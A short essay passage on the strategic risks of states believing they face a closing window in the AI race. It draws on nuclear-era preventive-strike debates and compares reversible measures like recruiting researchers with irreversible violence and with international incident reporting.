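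Belief in a closing window is dangerous even if it is mistaken. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival's pursuit of a decisive weapon can tempt states "to act before their window closes." They recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States did neither, and it has coexisted with both arsenals since. If Washington and Beijing each believed they had only a few months left to act, each would have reason to fear that the other was about to do so, and would have less time to check a false report.

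The argument for acting soon is much stronger for job offers and visas than for violence. A country that recruits researchers early can stop at any time and still has their work if the supposed window never existed, but killing them can't be undone. Chan and colleagues want countries to share information about AI incidents and agree on norms for reporting early signs of a sudden acceleration. Such reports could calm exaggerated fears, but governments would have to choose the contents carefully, because a rival that learned a laboratory was short of people rather than chips would also learn where pressure might work.
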